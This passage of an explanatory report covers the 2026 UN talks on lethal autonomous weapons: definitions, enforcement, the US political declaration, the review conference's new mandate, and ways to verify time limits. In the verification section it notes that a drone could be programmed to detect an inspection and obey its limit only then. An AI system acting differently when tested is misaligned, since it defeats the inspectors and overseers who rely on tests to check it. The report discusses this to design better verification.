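How a commander chooses targets also affects which weapons the definition covers. In a statement for the record on 4 September, transcribed by the United Nations, the chair distinguished between a group of targets that military staff have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category such as tanks, within which the weapon makes its own choice. The definition still covers a weapon that chooses within a category. It seems to exclude a weapon sent against one identified formation, so any limits on duration or learning would not apply to that weapon.

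The clause on mission parameters stayed in the draft. The chair had replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer. Turkey accepted the clause on the understanding that it does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised. Under the revised text, states "must" carry out legal reviews, although Turkey recorded that it took this to cover only the duties each state already has.

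When he presented the revision, in den Bosch mentioned no change to the deactivation clause, though delegates kept negotiating the paragraphs on human control that evening. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

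### No authority to order a recall

The December version leaves enforcement to the state that owns the weapon. Each state must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war. It may share its methods of legal review with others, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets. The text provides for no inspectors, and no outside body can order a state to stop using a weapon.

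A neighbouring state that believed version 7 was hitting buses could raise the matter at a meeting, but it could not force a decision the way a single complaining government could under the Iran deal's snapback. Giving the convention's members this power would not help much unless they also changed how they decide, because under the consensus rule the state that owns a weapon could veto its recall.

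### The political declaration of 2023

The United States had already proposed a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By the end of 2024, more than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

Under the declaration, governments should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This is closer to a recall than the Geneva clause because it includes a reason for switching the system off. The declaration also covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, whereas the Geneva text covers only lethal autonomous weapons. If a system keeps learning, governments should make sure, for example through monitoring, that its critical safety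 features have not degraded.

The declaration is weaker in other respects. It calls for the ability to deactivate a system but doesn't require anyone to use that ability, and it sets no end date for an authorisation. It has no legal force and no inspectors, so a government can stop following it without formally leaving or telling anyone. Its standing in 2026 is therefore hard to judge. The United States still prefers voluntary rules, but Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which treats slow testing as an obstacle, is in tension with the declaration's call for rigorous testing throughout a system's life.

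### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended on 21 November, a day late. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to launch negotiations on binding rules, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues the group had left open, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

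The conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that governments will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted, and that the group is to make a recommendation on the question. "Elaborate" commits governments to more than discussion, but it does not require those that oppose a binding treaty to accept one.

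The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers these weapons. In September, China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

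The counts of how many states want a treaty vary because they measure different things:

- Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries worldwide that support binding rules and about a dozen that oppose them, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.
- At the conference itself, the coalition recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
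- More than 70 states had said by September that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number of convention members among them at 66 in August.

Support is broad by any of these counts, but under the consensus rule any one of the 128 members can block agreement.

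The group's new mandate works like a sunset clause, because it ends after 2028 unless the members reach consensus again to extend it. If they do nothing, the talks stop and states remain free to build the weapons, so delay favours governments that do not want a treaty. The seven states could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with the mine ban. That would probably produce stronger rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not sign them.

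### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that the law of war applies to every weapon, including those that use AI. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

Much of the rolling text, as the draft rules are known, repeats duties that already exist in law. An army may not attack civilians or use a weapon that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, whether or not a computer chooses the target. The law also has something like a recall for a single attack, since those responsible must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

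Governments that want a treaty reply that the law of war was not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria warns that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. For example, the duty to cancel an attack does not specify how long a drone may fly without a link to an operator. A missile that nobody can stop for 30 seconds after launch is widely accepted, but two legal advisers could cite the same rule and disagree about whether to approve a drone that searches for targets on its own for six hours.

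The rules on mines are the best precedent. The law of war already applied to mines in 1996, but governments still agreed on exact time limits and failure rates, and both Russia and the United States accepted them. The general law is probably enough to prohibit a weapon that attacks everything in its path, but it can't provide the time limit a manufacturer needs to set a timer.

Some autonomous weapons may prove to protect civilians, which is an argument against banning them. It is a weak argument against a rule that they must switch off, because a drone can develop a fault even if it identifies targets better than a soldier does.

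### Whether outsiders could check a software time limit

If governments agreed that a drone could search for targets for no more than two hours, an inspector could launch one and check whether it stopped on time. This would show only that one drone with one version of the software met the limit on the day of the test. The drone could also be programmed to detect a test and apply the limit only then. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test.

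Reading the program would be more reliable, but few armies would allow it. In its statement of 4 September, Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Engineers could reduce the problem by putting the timer on a separate small chip that cuts power to the weapon. A timer needs only a few lines of ordinary code, so an inspector could read them without seeing the targeting model. The inspector would still have to confirm that the other drones contain the same chip and that no wire bypasses it.

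A drone could also send the inspector a signed report with the hash of its software, as in the recall of version 7. But the owner has to connect the drone and let it send the report. The doubts about whether a chip can protect its keys from a physical attack also matter more here, because the attacker would be the drone's owner, who can work on the chip for as long as he likes.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armies keep a sealed electronic record of each attack as evidence of human control. They would give an international body only a hash of the record, which would not reveal the record's contents. If another government later complained, the army would hand over the record, and the body could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

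The same method could record when a drone took off and when it last attacked. It would expose an army that rewrote its records after a complaint, but not one that entered false times from the start. An army could also leave out an attack, though a wreck with no matching record would be evidence against it.

Wreckage, such as the unencrypted computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone, may be the most realistic source of evidence at present. But the enemy has to recover a drone first, usually after the attack, and neutral governments may not trust what one side in a war reports about the other's weapons.

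It is easier to check a physical limit. An electric drone can stay active for at most

t = E / P

where E is the energy in its battery and P the power it uses. With 500 watt-hours and a consumption of 500 watts in flight, it can fly for one hour whatever its software does. An inspector can measure the battery without reading any code. But if the drone lands and waits on 5 watts, with only a small sensor running, the same battery lasts 100 hours, and the drone has become something like a mine that can fly. The owner can also fit a larger battery after the inspector has left. A battery limit would therefore work best for small drones that have no room for a bigger one, and the inspector would have to measure their consumption on the ground as well as in the air.
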